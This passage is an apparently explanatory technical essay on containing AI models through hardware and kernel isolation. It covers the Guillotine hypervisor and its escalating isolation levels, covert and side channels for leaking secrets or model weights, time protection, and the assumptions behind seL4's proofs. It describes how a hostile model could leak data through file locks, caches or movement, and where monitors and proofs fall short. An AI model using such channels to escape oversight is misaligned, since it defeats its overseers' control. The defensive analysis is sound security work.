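Agents' virtual machines can take up a lot of memory. They are nearly idle while they wait for the model, then need the memory when they run a tool. Afterwards, the host often can't detect which memory is free. Wu and colleagues changed the guest's kernel and Firecracker so that the agent's software could report this to the host. In recorded runs of six tasks with each of three coding agents, the host used 34% to 45% less memory for the agents' work, while the agents took 1% to 5% longer. But the change gives the guest a new way to send instructions to the hypervisor, and the code that handles those instructions becomes part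 of the trusted computing base.

### Guillotine's separate cores

In all the arrangements so far, the model's code and the software that confines it can take turns on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in the cores' caches and other internal storage, and the model may be able to use timing to learn something about the confining software. The Guillotine design by Mickens and colleagues avoids this by running the two on different cores.

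Model cores run only the model and its supporting software, while hypervisor cores run the software that controls the model. Each group has its own memory and caches, and no wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or switch it off, but a model core has no such control over a hypervisor core.

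The model cores can't access any devices directly, not even a GPU. They have to use ports, which are capabilities that the hypervisor grants for particular devices. If the robot used this design, a request to the motor would work like this:

1. The model core writes the requested speed and steering angle into a region of memory that both groups of cores can access.
2. It writes to the address of the motor's port, which sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
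3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the motor controller itself.
4. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

A filter limits how many interrupts the model can send, so the model can't keep the hypervisor too busy to do anything else. As with the robot's request queue, the hypervisor would have to copy each request before checking it.

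An ordinary hypervisor has to divide one memory between several guests, schedule them and simulate parts of the processor. Guillotine instead gives the model its own cores and memory to manage. Mickens and colleagues argue that this would make the hypervisor's code smaller and easier to prove correct.

### The ban on new executable pages

A page-table entry can also record whether the processor may run a page's contents as instructions. After loading the model's software, a hypervisor core locks this part of the model core's memory hardware so that the model can't create new executable pages or change existing ones. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from improving itself by rewriting its own code.

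The lock would stop the model from adding machine code on the model cores, but the model could still write and run new programs if its software includes an interpreter. A Python interpreter, for example, reads programs as data and carries out their instructions, so new programs do not need a new executable page. The weights are also data, and changing them changes the model. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting pages that contain weights when they compare Guillotine with earlier work, but their detailed design covers only executable pages.

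Another gap is that the lock on the model cores doesn't cover the programs that GPUs run, so the hypervisor would have to recognise and refuse new GPU programs when the model sends them. The lock would also break useful software that generates machine code as it runs, including some machine-learning libraries.

### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine can restrict a model gradually, or physically destroy the equipment it runs on.

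| Level | What happens to the model | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its ports under the normal rules | – |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity | A change of settings |
| Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them | A change of settings |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and the system physically disconnects power and network cables | Reconnecting the cables |
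| Decapitation | The system also damages the cables | Replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulses destroy the cores and the infrastructure around them | Rebuilding the installation |

The hypervisor's software can move the model to a stricter isolation level without approval, for example after an alarm from a program that looks for misbehaviour, but it can't move the model to a looser one. People make other changes through a separate control console, which has seven administrators. Three must agree to tighten the isolation and five to loosen it. If an attacker tricked or bribed four administrators, they couldn't loosen the isolation or stop the other three from tightening it. But the same rule lets three dishonest or mistaken administrators order the destruction of a data centre. Requiring more votes for the two destructive levels would reduce that risk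 but could delay a response in an emergency.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. The system goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor's software detects a serious internal error. These checks cover a crash or a broken connection, but hostile code that took over the hypervisor could keep sending heartbeats, so the administrators would need some other sign that something was wrong.

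Going offline can itself be dangerous, as when a vehicle stops on a tram line. Mickens and colleagues give industrial equipment as an example of what a model might control, and some of that equipment would need a simple backup controller if the model went offline.

### Would Guillotine work?

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a 2025 workshop as a direction for research. They didn't build a prototype or measure anything, so it is unknown how much the design would slow a model or how well it would resist attack.

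GPU requests could be a serious bottleneck, since every one has to pass through the hypervisor. If Guillotine delayed each piece of work as much as NVIDIA's confidential mode does, a step that sends 181 pieces separately would take about 2.2 milliseconds longer. Sending them together would avoid most of that delay, but the hypervisor would still have to examine every piece. It is also unclear what the hypervisor should look for. A speed limit is easy to check, but a GPU request might be a list of calculations on billions of numbers, with nothing to show what they are for.

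GPUs can also use DMA to access memory. In Guillotine, the hypervisor cores control the GPUs, but the GPUs run programs from the model, so a hostile program might try to reach the hypervisor's memory. An IOMMU could block this, but Mickens and colleagues don't describe one. Without it, a GPU program could bypass the separation between the two groups of cores.

The detector, which decides whether the model is misbehaving, is the most doubtful part of Guillotine. It has access to the model's inputs, outputs and internal state, but Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box and include it in the trusted computing base. They suggest existing methods, such as filtering suspicious outputs or interrupting calculations that use harmful parts of the network. If these methods miss a harmful request that looks normal, the hypervisor will carry it out.

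False alarms are also a problem. If a model receives a million requests a day and the detector wrongly raises an alarm for one in 10,000, there are 100 false alarms a day. If each one tightened the isolation, five administrators would have to approve every return to normal. They would probably start approving these changes without looking closely, or make the detector less sensitive.

Guillotine also needs new processors. A manufacturer would have to design the separate cores, memories and control connections, and probably wouldn't do so without customers. Mickens and colleagues want governments to require such systems for models that pose serious risks to society, and to inspect the buildings that house them. They also suggest limiting the legal liability of companies that use Guillotine, to compensate them for its higher running costs.

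The paper argues that the design's costs, such as the work of proving the hypervisor correct, are worthwhile because the aim is to prevent a model from threatening human existence. It acknowledges that such models didn't exist when it was written, so its argument couldn't be tested against real cases. It compares the situation to climate change and social media, where people identified problems early but responded late. These precedents are a good reason to start research on the design. Requiring companies to use it would need better evidence, because a law could commit them to expensive hardware that doesn't prevent the intended harms.

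A builder can get some of the same protection from ordinary hardware. Anjali and Swift describe separate physical machines as the extreme case in which programs share no resources. The robot could have one circuit board for the model and camera and another for the gate, the motor driver and the radio, with a single cable between them for requests. A model that took over everything on its own board, including the kernel, could still only send messages to the gate. The builder couldn't pause individual cores or lock executable pages as in Guillotine, and would have to buy and power a second board. But the gate's board could cut power to the model's board when the operator sends a stop command.

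## Information that leaks around the access rules

Most builders will run the model on the same processor as other programs, and the model can then pass information to those programs without breaking any rule in the access table. Two circuit boards joined by one cable share very little.

Suppose the robot's builder adds a map program that uses the radio to download pavement closures. The model's camera frames show people keying in entry codes, but the model can send the operator only eight status codes. The map program can send anything over the radio but never receives a camera frame. If hostile code controls both programs, it could leak the entry codes even though the access table gives the programs no way to exchange messages.

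### Signalling with a file lock

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a running program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. In one of Lampson's examples, a program can leak information with only permission to read a file. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. On the robot, the model and the map program might share a file of street names, which the model can only read and the map program can also change. The model opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The map program tries to open the file for writing and takes a refusal to mean 1. This works even though the model writes nothing and the kernel enforces every rule correctly.

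The builder can close this channel by giving each program its own copy of the file, but the model can still signal by varying how busy it keeps the processor. Lampson thought a builder would have to list every channel and block each one, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. The victim can't help much with the search because, as Lampson noted, a leak of confidential data generally leaves no sign.

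### Covert channels and side channels

A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed or authorised it for communication. The term usually implies that the sender cooperates, as the model does when it opens the file. In a side channel, the sender is a victim that leaks information by working normally.

Channels also differ in what the receiver observes. In a storage channel, the receiver checks something the sender has changed, such as whether a file is locked. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* explains that a timing channel conveys information through when something happens. Combined with the previous distinction, this gives four kinds of channel, and the robot could have all of them.

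| | The sender cooperates (covert channel) | The sender is a victim (side channel) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The map program checks whether the model has a shared file open | The model sees the free disk space shrink and infers how much the gate has logged |
| Timing | The map program notices that it runs more slowly when the model is busy | The model times its own work to learn when the gate uses a secret key |

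The distinction between storage and timing channels isn't sharp. If the map program waits for the file and measures the wait, the same lock becomes a timing channel.

Covert channels matter most when the model has no easier way to send information. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) tries to prevent only side channels in a public cloud, because virtual machines there can communicate with the outside world anyway. Similarly, if an AI agent has internet access, a builder gains little by closing the covert channels between it and other programs, but should still stop it from learning another customer's keys through a side channel.

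An innocent program can be the sender in a covert channel. Processors often start executing instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. The Spectre attack exploited this to make fragments of innocent programs leave traces of secrets in the processor's internal state, where an attacker could detect them by measuring how long operations took.

A program can also leak information without a second program on the machine to receive it. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program accessed memory in a pattern that produced radio interference, and a modified mobile phone nearby picked it up. An operating system can't do much to prevent this, and the robot works on public pavements, where someone could bring a receiver close to it.

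### Noninterference

To prove that nothing leaks, a builder needs a definition that covers channels nobody has thought of. Goguen and Meseguer supplied one, noninterference, in 1982. SRI, the research institute where the theory began, summarises it as requiring that nothing one security domain does can influence the outputs another domain sees later. A security domain is a group of programs that the policy treats as a single unit.

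Purdue's *Noninterference*, a lecture on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, describes their model of a computer as a machine that moves between states and produces outputs as users perform operations. Call the domain that holds the secrets "high" and the domain that must not learn them "low". On the robot, the model is high because it sees the camera frames, and the map program is low. Let w be any sequence of actions by both, and let a be any action by the low domain. The system has noninterference if, for every w and every a:

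`output(run(w), a) = output(run(purge(w)), a)`

Here run(w) is the system's state after the actions in w, and purge(w) is w with every high action removed. The low domain's observations must therefore be the same as if the high domain had done nothing.

The shared file fails this test. Let w be a single action, in which the model opens the file, and let a be the map program's attempt to open it for writing. After w, the system refuses a. But purge(w) is empty, because the only action in w is high, so after purge(w) the attempt succeeds. The outputs differ, and one such difference is enough to show that the system lacks noninterference.

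*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two runs whose starting states differ only in the secret. For example, someone enters the code 4071 in one run and 9925 in the other. If the map program can't distinguish the runs, it has received no information about the code.

The formula covers only what the builder counts as an output. If the builder doesn't count how long an action takes, a system can satisfy the formula and still have timing channels. For example, the seL4 kernel's confidentiality theorem rules out storage channels but doesn't cover timing channels.

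Noninterference is also too strict for some pairs of programs. The builder can require it between the model and the map program, but not between the model and the operator's screen, which the model has to influence so that the operator knows when the robot is blocked.

### How long a secret takes to leak

If a builder can't close a channel, the channel's speed determines which secrets are at risk. Suppose the model and the map program each run once every 10 ms, and the map program receives one bit each time. The channel then carries 100 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 2.56 seconds, while a one-terabyte file of model weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2,500 years.

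Real channels have errors, because other programs also affect the timing. If each bit has a probability p of arriving wrong, the capacity, which is the highest rate at which a good code can deliver information almost without error, is:

`C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)` bits per use

For p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531, so the channel's capacity falls to about 53 bits a second. A 10% error rate removes 47% of the capacity because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, and the sender has to add enough extra bits for the receiver to identify them. At an error rate of 50% the capacity is zero, because the received bits carry no information about the bits that were sent.

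| Secret | Size in bits | Time without errors | Time with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit entry code | 14 | 0.14 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 | 2.56 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| One uncompressed camera frame | 2,457,600 | 6.8 hours | 12.9 hours |
| One-terabyte weight file | 8,000,000,000,000 | 2,500 years | 4,800 years |

Adding noise to a channel does little to protect small secrets. To make a 256-bit key take a year to leak, the builder would have to slow the channel to one bit every 34 hours.

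Large secrets are safer because they take longer to leak, but a model can shorten that time by choosing what to send. A camera frame takes hours, but a model that reads the entry code in the picture can send just the code in a fraction of a second. Many machines can also share the work. If a thousand robots held the same weight file and each leaked a different part, they would need two and a half years. But an ordinary network connection of one gigabit per second would carry the file in about 2.2 hours, so anyone protecting weights should deal with the permitted connections first.

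### Time protection

The fastest channels between programs on one computer often use caches, small memories close to the processor that keep copies of recently used data. Two programs that use the same cache share its limited space. If the model uses a lot of memory, its data pushes the map program's data out of the cache, and the map program's next reads take longer.

One response is to take away the receiver's clock. According to lecture notes from Purdue, Lipner considered this in 1975, proposing that each program have only a virtual time that depended on its own activity. He concluded that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, and users would still have a sense of time from outside the system. Ge and colleagues also consider removing the clock infeasible except in very constrained systems. Their alternative, time protection, removes competition for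 shared hardware by either dividing the hardware between domains or resetting it whenever one domain takes over from another.

The kernel can divide the larger caches between programs by choosing which memory pages each program gets. In these caches, a page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold its data, and pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". The number of colours is S/(wP), where S is the cache size, P is the page size and w is the associativity (the number of places where a given piece of data can go). Ge and colleagues tested an Intel processor with 4 KB pages and a 256 KB second-level cache with an associativity of 8, which gives 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. The kernel could give four colours to the model and four to the map program, so that neither could push the other's data out of the cache.

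The first-level data cache on the same processor holds 32 KB, which gives only one colour, so the kernel can't divide it and has to empty it. When the model's time is up, the kernel does the following:

1. It blocks interrupts from devices that belong to the model, because the model could otherwise signal by making a device interrupt the map program.
2. It switches to a separate copy of the kernel for the map program. Two programs that share one copy can signal through the traces that their system calls leave in the cache.
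3. It flushes the first-level caches and the processor's other internal records, such as its predictions of which way a program will branch.
4. It reads the few pieces of data that all copies of the kernel still share, so that they are in the cache whatever the model did.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer went off, then starts the map program.

The wait is necessary because flushing takes longer when the cache holds more modified data. Without it, the model could send information by changing how long the flush takes.

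Ge and colleagues measured how much information each channel carried per use, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). They also shuffled their data to find the largest value that chance would normally produce if there were no leak.

| Channel | Before | With time protection | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First-level data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
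| Second-level cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Length of the flush, Intel | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the flush, Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

In the shared-kernel test, the sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver counted how much of its data had left the cache. The channel carried 395 bits a second even though the programs' own memory already had separate cache colours. Ge and colleagues also reproduced a known side-channel attack, in which a program on another core recovered a secret key from the timing of a victim's decryption, and found that colouring the cache hid that timing completely.

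The second-level cache on the Intel processor still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need next and which the kernel could not reset. Switching off the prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, against a chance level of 4.1.

They treat anything below 1 millibit as closed or negligible, but whether so small a leak matters depends on the size of the secret. If the remaining 0.6 millibits in the shared-kernel test were a real leak, then at one use every 2 ms it would carry 0.3 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. The same rate would be negligible for a weight file, which is far larger.

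The overhead was modest. Switching between domains took about 30 microseconds on both processors, compared with less than 2 without protection. The alternative, emptying all the caches, took 271 microseconds on the Intel processor and 414 on the Arm one. When four test programs each shared a core with an attacker, full protection made them between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

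With the Intel processor's fixed wait of 58.8 microseconds per switch, switching to the model and away again every 10 ms would take 1.2% of the robot's processor time. Fixed time slots might be a bigger problem, because the gate could no longer interrupt the model to handle a stop command.

Time protection can stop covert channels only if one domain runs at a time, because programs on different cores can signal through their shared connection to main memory. Giving the model its own cores, as Guillotine does, removes the need to flush shared core state, but the memory connection is still shared unless each group of cores has its own memory. Ge and colleagues did not test time protection on GPUs, where large models do most of their computation.

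### How far the proof had got by 2026

Measurements can reveal channels but can't prove that none remain. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) therefore proposed a proof for seL4, whose existing verification did not model time. The proof would apply only to hardware that meets certain conditions, such as letting the kernel reset everything that affects timing.

The Intel and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested didn't offer this. Buckley and colleagues instead used an open-source RISC-V processor with a new instruction that resets all of a core's hidden state and waits for a fixed time. Adding the instruction enlarged the chip by only 0.4%.

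A proof about timing would seem to need the exact order in which a program accesses memory, but processors reorder accesses in ways that manufacturers don't publish. Buckley and colleagues avoid this by keeping a list of every address that the kernel might touch while it works for one domain. They then prove their result for every possible order of access to those addresses. Their theorem has three main conditions:

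- The kernel already keeps secrets in the ordinary sense, even when the proof counts the list as something that could reveal them.
- Every address on the list is in the running domain's own part of memory.
- Every switch between domains flushes and waits correctly.

According to the theorem, if the conditions hold and the hardware behaves as specified, no secret reaches a cache or clock while another domain can observe it. The theorem didn't show that seL4 met the conditions, and much of that work remained in 2023. It also covered only a single core and domains that never communicate.

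The attempt at a proof still revealed a weakness that the measurements had missed. When the kernel reads its shared data before a switch, as in step 4, the cache doesn't necessarily end up in a known state, because the result depends on which data the cache discards, and manufacturers rarely publish the rule for this. Buckley and colleagues concluded that almost all of the shared data could be divided between domains, and that the kernel always accessed the small remainder in the same order. On their processor, separate kernel copies reduced the shared-kernel channel from 9.6 millibits to 0.1, the chance level.

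Extending the result to the kernel's code is difficult because code can obey a specification and still leak information. For example, Buckley and colleagues describe a specification that lets a function return any integer, which code can satisfy by returning a secret number.

In a July talk, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) listed the proof for seL4's abstract specification as in progress, with work continuing on the step from that specification to the C code. *Where are we with time protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that by September a new approach had removed the main reason the project kept breaking seL4's existing proofs, but verification was still under way. seL4 therefore had no finished proof that it prevents timing channels, even for programs that never communicate.

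Such a proof wouldn't cover the robot anyway, because the model has to send requests to the gate. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) shows why one-way communication is harder to protect. If the model writes to a page that the gate reads, the gate's reads can change what is in the cache. The model can notice this the next time it uses the page, so information flows back from the gate. The kernel could copy data between separate pages, which is slow, or reserve part of the cache for shared pages, which wastes space. Sison's group is now building a version for a RISC-V platform whose cache lets the kernel flush one part at a time, but has yet to prove that this version works.

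### Allowing only a few bits out

A builder who can't find every channel can instead let almost nothing out of the whole machine. The strictest version limits the AI to a few multiple-choice answers. Babcock and colleagues, who trace this idea to Yampolskiy, argue that so few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. Twenty yes-or-no answers contain at most 20 bits, which is enough to leak an entry code but less than a tenth of a 256-bit key.

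The limit has to apply to the timing of the answers as well as their content. If the model can choose which second of a minute to send one of the robot's three-bit status codes, that choice carries another 5.9 bits, nearly twice as much as the code. The gate could prevent this by sending exactly one code at the end of every minute, with a "no change" code for when nothing has changed. A 256-bit key would then take at least 86 minutes to leak, but the operator would wait up to a minute to learn that the robot was stuck.

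Movement is much harder to restrict. The model sends ten requests a second of 32 bits each, so the queue carries up to 320 bits a second, more than three times as much as the covert channel in the earlier calculation. Someone watching the wheels couldn't read all of that, but the model could use a coarser code that they could read. Limiting the gate to four requests (stop, left, right and straight on) would make the robot steer badly, and the model could still send 20 bits a second to anyone who could see the robot. At that rate, sending the key would take about 13 seconds.

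Babcock and colleagues include limiting a model to a few bits of output among the expensive strategies, but they don't measure how much less useful it makes the model. That depends on whether people can write down the possible answers in advance. A model limited this way can choose between two bridge designs that engineers have already drawn, but it can't produce a design, write a program or explain its choice. Even a 3,000-character description takes about 24,000 bits without compression. The model's answers can also be wrong or dishonest, because the limit controls only how much information gets out. The bits also add up, so a laboratory that asks 20 yes-or-no questions a day lets out 7,300 bits in a year.

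When a machine has to produce a lot of output, it is usually better to keep secrets away from the model. The robot's model doesn't need the gate's keys, so the builder can store them on the gate's circuit board. The model does need to see the pavement, but a separate program could blur keypads and faces in each frame before passing it on. That program would become part of the trusted computing base, and any keypad it missed would still reach the model.

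## What a proof about a kernel establishes

Even if the robot's builder keeps secrets from the model, the kernel still has to block the model's access to the motor. A proof can show that a kernel stops every attack of a certain kind, not just the particular attacks tested, provided that its stated assumptions hold. The best-known kernel with a proof is the microkernel seL4. In 2009, its developers completed the first machine-checked proof that an operating system kernel's code does what its specification requires. They have since extended the proof to cover the binary code and security properties.

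### From a specification to the binary

The proof starts from an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each system call does. Under this specification, for example, a process can send a message only if it holds a capability with the right to send. The specification leaves out how the kernel finds that capability in memory.

The next step is to prove that the C code refines the specification, which means that the code can do only what the specification allows:

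`behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)`

If the specification never lets a process send without the right capability, the C code never does either. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, stresses that the kernel does what the specification describes "and nothing more". A hostile model therefore has no undocumented system call to discover. Refinement also rules out common bugs such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

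People wrote most of this proof by hand, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked it. The first version took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so the kernel has to be small. Linux has about 2,000 times as much code as seL4. If its specification were larger by the same factor, verifying Linux in one piece would take 44 million person-years. Splitting it into 2,000 equal, independent modules would reduce this to 22,000 person-years, but real modules depend on each other.

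The processor runs binary code, which a compiler produces from the C code. The compiler that seL4 uses, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own and could contain bugs or a hidden back door. Verifying GCC would be a huge task, so seL4's developers check its output instead. Heiser describes the method:

1. A tool translates the binary into a graph of the steps it can take, using a mathematical model of the processor's instructions.
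2. Another tool translates the C code into the same kind of graph.
3. The tools rewrite the C graph to imitate the compiler's optimisations.
4. Automatic solvers compare the two graphs in small pieces and try to prove that each pair has the same effect.

No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, but GCC's changes are predictable enough for the method to work on seL4. The method also handles ambiguities in C, because the two graphs would not match if the compiler's interpretation of a line differed from the one used in the proof.

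A kernel that matches its specification could still be insecure, because the specification might let any process write anywhere. So the developers also proved that the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability when the builder configures the system correctly.

The availability proof covers memory but not processor time. The kernel never allocates memory for a process from a common supply, so a process that needs another page table has to provide the memory for it. The model therefore can't use up memory that the gate needs.

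The confidentiality proof uses a version of noninterference in which information may flow only along routes that the policy allows. The robot's policy could allow routes from the model to the gate and from the gate to the radio, but no direct route from the model to the radio. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved this property in *seL4* for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The guarantee applies only between security domains that seL4 schedules separately, so it doesn't apply between the model and the map program if a builder puts both in one domain.

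### The integrity theorem

*seL4 enforces integrity* proves two connected results. Both use a policy, P, that lists the rights each subject may have over the others, where a subject is a program or a group of programs together with its memory. Suppose the code of subject a runs for one step, which may include a system call. Let s be the state of the machine before the step and s′ the state after it. A state fits P if P lists every right that one subject has over another in that state. In simplified notation:

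```
Authority confinement:
  if s fits P, then s′ fits P

Integrity:
  if s fits P, then for every object x,
    s′(x) = s(x), or a owns x, or P lets a change x in this way
```

The seL4 integrity theorems show that no program can gain a right that the policy doesn't list or change anything that the policy doesn't let it change. *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) describes the policy as a mandatory limit. Programs can still pass capabilities to each other as they like within that limit.

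The robot's policy contains the same permissions as its access table. Let x be the page of memory where the motor driver stores its target speed. The driver owns x, and the policy gives the model no right over the driver. Integrity therefore guarantees that a step of the model's code leaves x unchanged, so s′(x) = s(x). Authority confinement ensures that s′ also fits the policy, so the same argument applies to each of the model's later steps. The argument doesn't depend on the model's code, so it holds both for a faulty model and for one that has studied the kernel's source code.

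The theorem also limits the damage if the model takes over the gate. The policy lets the gate send messages to the motor driver but gives it no access to the driver's memory. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), explains that a program with only the right to send messages can change the receiver's message buffer and thread state, such as whether the receiver is waiting for a message. A hijacked gate could send dangerous commands, but it couldn't rewrite the driver's code or remove a speed limit built into that code.

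The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gate forwards only safe requests. Suppose the model writes a request for 90 kilometres an hour into the queue and a badly written gate forwards it. The model has changed only the queue, and the gate has changed only the driver's message buffer and thread state. The policy allows both changes, so the theorem still holds even if the robot drives down the pavement at that speed.

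A loose policy weakens the result further. If the model had the grant right over the gate from the earlier example, the policy would have to list everything the model could obtain through it, including the right to command the motor driver. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer imply that the model can't control the motor.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the proofs to apply to a real machine. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds that the system's builder must set up the access rights correctly. Each assumption leaves open an attack that the proofs don't rule out.

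| Assumption | What the proofs rely on | Attack on the robot if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as the mathematical model predicts | The model accesses memory in a pattern that flips bits in a page table |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of handwritten Arm code are correct, including the code that manages caches | The model triggers a bug in these lines and crashes the kernel |
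| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in a correct state | The model exploits a right that faulty start-up code left behind |
| DMA | No device overwrites the kernel's memory | A hijacked camera driver makes the camera overwrite the kernel |
| Configuration | The capabilities match the builder's policy | The model uses a capability for the motor that someone forgot to remove |
| Timing (confidentiality only) | Secrets don't affect timing that other programs can observe | The model signals to the map program through the cache |

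The hardware attack in the table, known as Rowhammer, needs only ordinary access to the model's own memory. In some memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row can change bits in a neighbouring row. The kernel's access rules can't forbid this, because each access is legitimate. Someone could also tamper with the robot's processor or memory while the robot is on the pavement.

The DMA assumption is a problem for almost any robot. The seL4 Foundation's answer is to verify the driver of every device that uses DMA, which would be very difficult for a GPU. An IOMMU can confine the device instead, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no verified version of seL4 that includes IOMMU support, so the builder would have to trust the code that sets it up. Even drivers for devices without DMA may need checking, because on some processors a write to a read-only device register can halt the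 machine.

Configuration is difficult because there are so many capabilities. *seL4 in Australia* says that a system with just two communicating processes already has about 50 kernel objects, and a real vehicle can have tens of thousands. Nobody could check that many by hand, so builders use tools such as CAmkES and its successor, the Microkit. The builder describes the programs and the connections between them, and the tool generates the capabilities and the code that hands them out at start-up.

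Researchers have partly verified these tools. For CAmkES, they proved that the generated capabilities allow the same connections between programs as the builder's description. Klein and colleagues also had a proof for a precise model of the start-up program, but not for its code. Heiser wrote in January 2025 that the proofs for the Microkit were incomplete and based on an older version. Someone building a robot with the Microkit at that time would still have had to trust part of the process that turns the description into a running system.

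The specification could also be wrong. Proving security theorems about it reduces this risk, but people still have to judge whether the theorems mean what they intended. The kernel's access to its own memory is another weak point. The Foundation proved a set of conditions for this access to work, but says Isabelle/HOL can't confirm that the set is complete. A bug in Isabelle/HOL is less worrying, because a small core program checks every proof, and it has checked many besides this one.

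### Bugs outside the proofs

The Foundation reports that nobody has found a defect in seL4's verified code since the correctness proof was finished in 2009, but it has found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover.

Two of these affected verified versions for Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The more serious bug was in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm and had been in every earlier version. If a program requested cache maintenance for a page that was no longer in use, the kernel would crash because it didn't check the page first. On the robot, a crash would stop the gate, but the motor might keep turning at its last speed.

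To trigger that bug, a program needed the right to map and unmap its own memory. CAmkES and the Microkit don't give programs the necessary capabilities, but a program with a capability for unused memory could have created what it needed. Withholding unused memory from the model would therefore have prevented this crash, and it also blocked the attack through the gate's grant right.

The other bug was in the code that switches between programs. With careful timing, one virtual machine's kernel could change a processor register that another virtual machine's kernel was about to read. The Foundation rated the bug medium severity.

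Versions without proofs had worse problems. On some x86 processors, a hostile virtual machine could work with its monitor to run any code in kernel mode. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had already fixed another bug in x86 virtualisation that let programs crash the kernel.

Later in 2026, the seL4 Foundation released seL4 version 17.0.0 after examining code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems found. Since seL4's source code and list of assumptions are public, a capable model could search the same code for flaws.

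The Foundation's record is impressive, but it covers only the verified code. A builder needs the whole kernel to work, and a critical bug remained in a verified version until July 2026. The proofs still make such bugs easier to look for, because reviewers can concentrate on the assembly code, boot code and hardware management instead of the whole kernel.

### Which versions had proofs in 2026

Each proof applies to particular kernel settings and a particular type of processor. The table shows the status of the proofs in early October 2026, based on the Foundation's lists and announcements and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

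| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86, without virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | No | No | No |
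| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit Arm | In progress | No | No | No |
| Multicore | In progress | No | No | No |

Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, recently finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Heiser had expected it by mid-2026. The proof matters for robots because many of their computers use 64-bit Arm processors. The verified version runs on the Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer with a GPU, but the proof doesn't cover the GPU.

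On 64-bit Arm, the builder still has to trust the compiler, and compilers sometimes mistranslate code. Version 16.0.0 of seL4, for example, fixed a case in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated one of the kernel's functions on RISC-V.

The mixed-criticality version provides the processor budgets that stop the model from taking time from the gate. In 2026, Proofcraft finished proving that this version's C code matches its specification on RISC-V. The work uncovered several bugs, which were fixed in version 16.0.0. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. Heiser expects verification of the mixed-criticality version to finish in 2027. Until then, a builder has to choose between a version with processor budgets and one with proved security.

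RISC-V also helps a builder who needs firm deadlines, because Heiser's group has redone its calculation of the longest time each system call can take, this time for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores. A builder who chooses one of these cores no longer has to rely on measurements.

None of the completed proofs covers a kernel running on several cores. With more than one core, two parts of the kernel can change the same data at once, and a proof has to account for every order in which the changes could happen. The developers are working on a version that gives each core its own copy of the kernel. In the meantime, the robot's builder could run the model and the gate on one core, or put them on separate boards, each running a single-core version of seL4.

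The coverage is much worse for servers that run large models, which typically have many x86 cores, several GPUs and virtual machines. On x86, seL4's proof applies only to a single core without virtual machines, and it doesn't cover integrity or confidentiality. A company that put seL4 on such a server might still benefit from the kernel's small size, but couldn't rely on the integrity theorem to contain the model.

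### CertiKOS and several cores

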